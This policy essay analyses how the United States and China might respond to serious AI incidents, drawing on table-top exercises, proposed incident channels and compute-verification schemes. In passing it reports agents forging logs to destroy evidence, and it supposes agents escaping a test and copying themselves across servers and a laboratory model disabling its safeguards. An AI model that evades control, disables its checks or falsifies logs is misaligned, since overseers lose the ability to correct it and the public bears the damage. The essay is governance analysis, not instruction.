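An AI incident can reveal both a danger and a capability worth having, whereas Chernobyl gave nobody a reason to want a reactor of the same design. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, an ability that made the model both frightening and desirable. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems, but none of them was Chinese. Brookings reports that a Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic refused.

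It is also hard to tell whether an incident was caused by error, misuse or a model's own conduct. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a water plant. An engineer may have connected the agent to the wrong network, a criminal may have told it to attack, or it may have pursued a goal that nobody gave it. The plant's operators would see much the same commands in all three cases. Agents may also destroy evidence, as they did in July by forging logs.

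Private companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model. The officials had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Xiao calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities understand the most advanced systems while governments have to manage a crisis.

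Companies and governments both have reasons to hide what they know. A developer that admits losing control of a model may face lawsuits, as OpenAI now does. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so it could not act against the developer without admitting its own failure. A government may also keep quiet because a rival could learn from the records how capable the model is or which networks are easy to enter.

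### Three hypothetical incidents

These three incidents are invented, and the arguments about them are reasoning, not forecasts.

| | Escaped agents | Disputed attack | Laboratory accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed? | People in both countries | People in one country | Almost nobody outside the laboratory |
| Who is blamed? | A developer that admits responsibility | The rival government, which denies it | The rival's laboratory |
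| What was learned about the prize? | Agents can disable a power grid | AI attacks work, and the rival may have the means | The rival is ahead |
| What could be agreed within weeks? | Joint containment and a halt to one kind of test | Preserving evidence and delaying retaliation | An assurance or a limited warning |

#### Escaped agents damage both countries

Suppose an American company's agents escape during a test, copy themselves onto servers around the world and cut off electricity in parts of Ohio and Guangdong. Within days the company confirms that the agents are its own.

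The case for coordination is strong here because neither government could remove the agents alone. In 2025, RAND ran four exercises in which American officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players thought an effective response would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Each country would also suffer from damage to the other. Tech Policy Press cites a warning that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID-19 pandemic. Technical help also has a small precedent, as an openly available Chinese model helped contain the July break-in, according to Xiao.

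The incident could also lead both countries to accelerate. An American company would have blacked out part of a Chinese province, and Chinese leaders could conclude that American developers are careless and that China needs more powerful models for its own defence. Military planners in both countries would have seen that such agents can shut down a power grid. Cooperation would also have a drawback, because each government would have to tell its rival which of its own networks the agents had entered.

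Within weeks, the two governments could share the technical traces that identify the agents, shut down infected servers, and suspend the kind of test that went wrong. A limit on building more powerful models would be much harder to agree on. Agreement would be most likely if investigators found that the failure came from a training method that developers in both countries use, because neither government could then blame the other.

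#### A damaging attack with disputed evidence

Suppose hospital computers fail across several American cities and patients die. Investigators find traces of a Chinese AI model, but the Chinese government denies involvement. The traces would prove little about who was responsible, because nearly all Chinese models are free to download and a criminal gang or another country could have used one.

RAND's exercises began with similar uncertainty about who was responsible. In the scenario, an attack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and call for forceful steps to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could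 hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options.

The players learned the true cause one week later in the game. A government that had mobilised by then might find it very hard to stand down, especially if its rival had mobilised too. The exercises cover only the American side, so they offer no evidence about what Chinese leaders would do.

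Acceleration seems the more likely response to this incident. The accused government could not easily prove its innocence, and opening its records might expose real cyber operations. The accuser would probably take a refusal as a sign of guilt. Officials who already wanted larger cyber forces could cite the deaths as a reason to build them. The best argument for coordination is that a war over a false accusation would be far worse for both countries than the original attack. An innocent government would also gain by helping to find the culprit.

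In the first weeks, the two governments might agree to preserve evidence, exchange samples of the malicious code and delay retaliation. Each could also take what Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" steps, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening critical infrastructure's defences, which are useful no matter who was responsible.

#### An accident reveals that a rival is ahead

Suppose a model in a Chinese laboratory disables its safeguards and wrecks the laboratory's data centre, and leaked records suggest the model had been doing AI research far beyond the ability of any American model.

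A different RAND exercise tested how Americans might react to news of a Chinese push for AGI, though without an accident. In its six sessions, described in another *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Their responses depended on what they already feared. Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage.

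The leaked records might also be wrong or easy to misread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently, because AI capabilities are hard to count. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) write in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that a state that believed, even mistakenly, that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first".

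One argument for coordination is that the accident showed China's lead was worth less than it looked, because the laboratory could not control its own model. China would want time to find the fault, and it might be able to pause for a while without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind, which needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. It takes that long because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

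News that a rival was ahead would be a reason to speed up, as it was after Sputnik. American companies would have their best chance to catch up while China made repairs. Chinese leaders would expect this, so they might not stop at all. Americans who blamed Chinese carelessness would have another reason to hurry, because they would want the safer side to win.

Governments could not agree on much quickly. China could assure others that the model was no longer running, but that would be hard to check. It could also warn them about the fault that caused the accident, but a detailed warning might help American engineers build a similar model.

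### What preparation would change

With a shared definition of an incident, governments would know when to call each other. In the European exercises, officials without agreed thresholds spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests a working definition of an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The escaped agents clearly qualify, but an accident confined to one laboratory might not.

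Chinese and American experts have already done some of this work. Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two countries also develop a common way of classifying risks by severity. Diplomats could adopt such definitions long before they agreed on any limits.

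Regular contact would make rivals more likely to answer each other's calls in a crisis. Elmgren and Koh note that China did not answer American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The separate military line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Elmgren and Koh recommend a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with routine exchanges to keep it working. Because it would cover only technical facts and not blame, the channel might stay open after a disputed attack, but it could not resolve the dispute.

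Each government would first have to decide who speaks for it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for both evaluating models and negotiating about their risks. China also has no body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Xiao therefore suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

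Joint investigation would matter most after a disputed attack, but existing proposals are modest. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that officials and industry representatives consult after an incident and review what happened. They model this on an agreement under which American and Chinese military officers discuss safety at sea. *Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal, adds confidential summaries within 48 hours and a review by developers from both countries. Neither proposal would give one country's investigators the right to search the other's laboratories. Without the original logs, investigators could compare accounts but might not be able to establish who gave an order.

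### Checking how a rival uses its computers

Any agreement to pause development would need verification. Most proposals would do this by tracking AI chips, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of them, while software is easy to copy and hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes rules that would apply above a "compute threshold", an amount of computing power large enough to make a violation possible.

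Inspectors would have to check what declared data centres were doing and make sure that no others existed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent ways of doing this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
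- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation. Determined governments could probably get around chip-based methods and monitoring devices until engineers develop them further. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that most other methods needed years of research.

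Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a known group of chips has done, but does not address how to find undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that this kind of work could also guide evaders.

Even good verification might work only for a time. In Gan's model, both countries stop developing more advanced AI but keep adding chips, so a country that cheated later in the pause could catch up faster. The trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. As the leading country's time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

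| Conditions in Gan's example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These figures depend on assumed values, so the direction of the changes matters more than the exact number of months. Gan applies the model to a five-year pause between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. No single improvement in the table would be enough.

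This kind of verification would help most after the laboratory accident, when the United States would want proof that China had stopped. It would do little to identify who was behind a disputed attack, because Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of chips for months, and an attacker could run a finished model on far fewer.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that conventional arms control can work for AI, because civilian and military uses are hard to separate. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware. That would reduce one source of suspicion without limiting how powerful the systems became.

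### Crisis first, or institutions first?

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The United Nations followed the Second World War, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima. On this view, governments will not give an AI institution real powers until something terrible happens. The argument would look much weaker if Washington and Beijing added binding duties to their incident channel without another shock.

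Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue instead that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. The European exercises offer some support for both views. The simulated crisis brought money and political will, but international negotiations were too slow to help while it lasted. Supporters of early institutions should change their minds if one side refuses to use a well-staffed channel in a serious incident.

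Sceptics doubt that either route will restrain a determined rival. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) says that American officials should not expect unenforceable or unverifiable guardrails to constrain China. A rival could also use talks to delay export controls while it catches up, or use inspections to learn how the most advanced models work. China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier channels.

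To avoid some of these problems, Brookings proposes exchanges on testing and safety in which neither side trades concessions. Each government would adopt only the precautions it considered worthwhile anyway. This would leave less to cheat on, but it would not stop a race that both governments wanted to win.

The sceptics should reconsider if China reports an embarrassing accident before American intelligence discovers it, or accepts inspections that could expose a violation. Their case would be stronger if evidence showed that a rival had sped up a secret programme during the talks, or had used what it learned in them to improve its own models.
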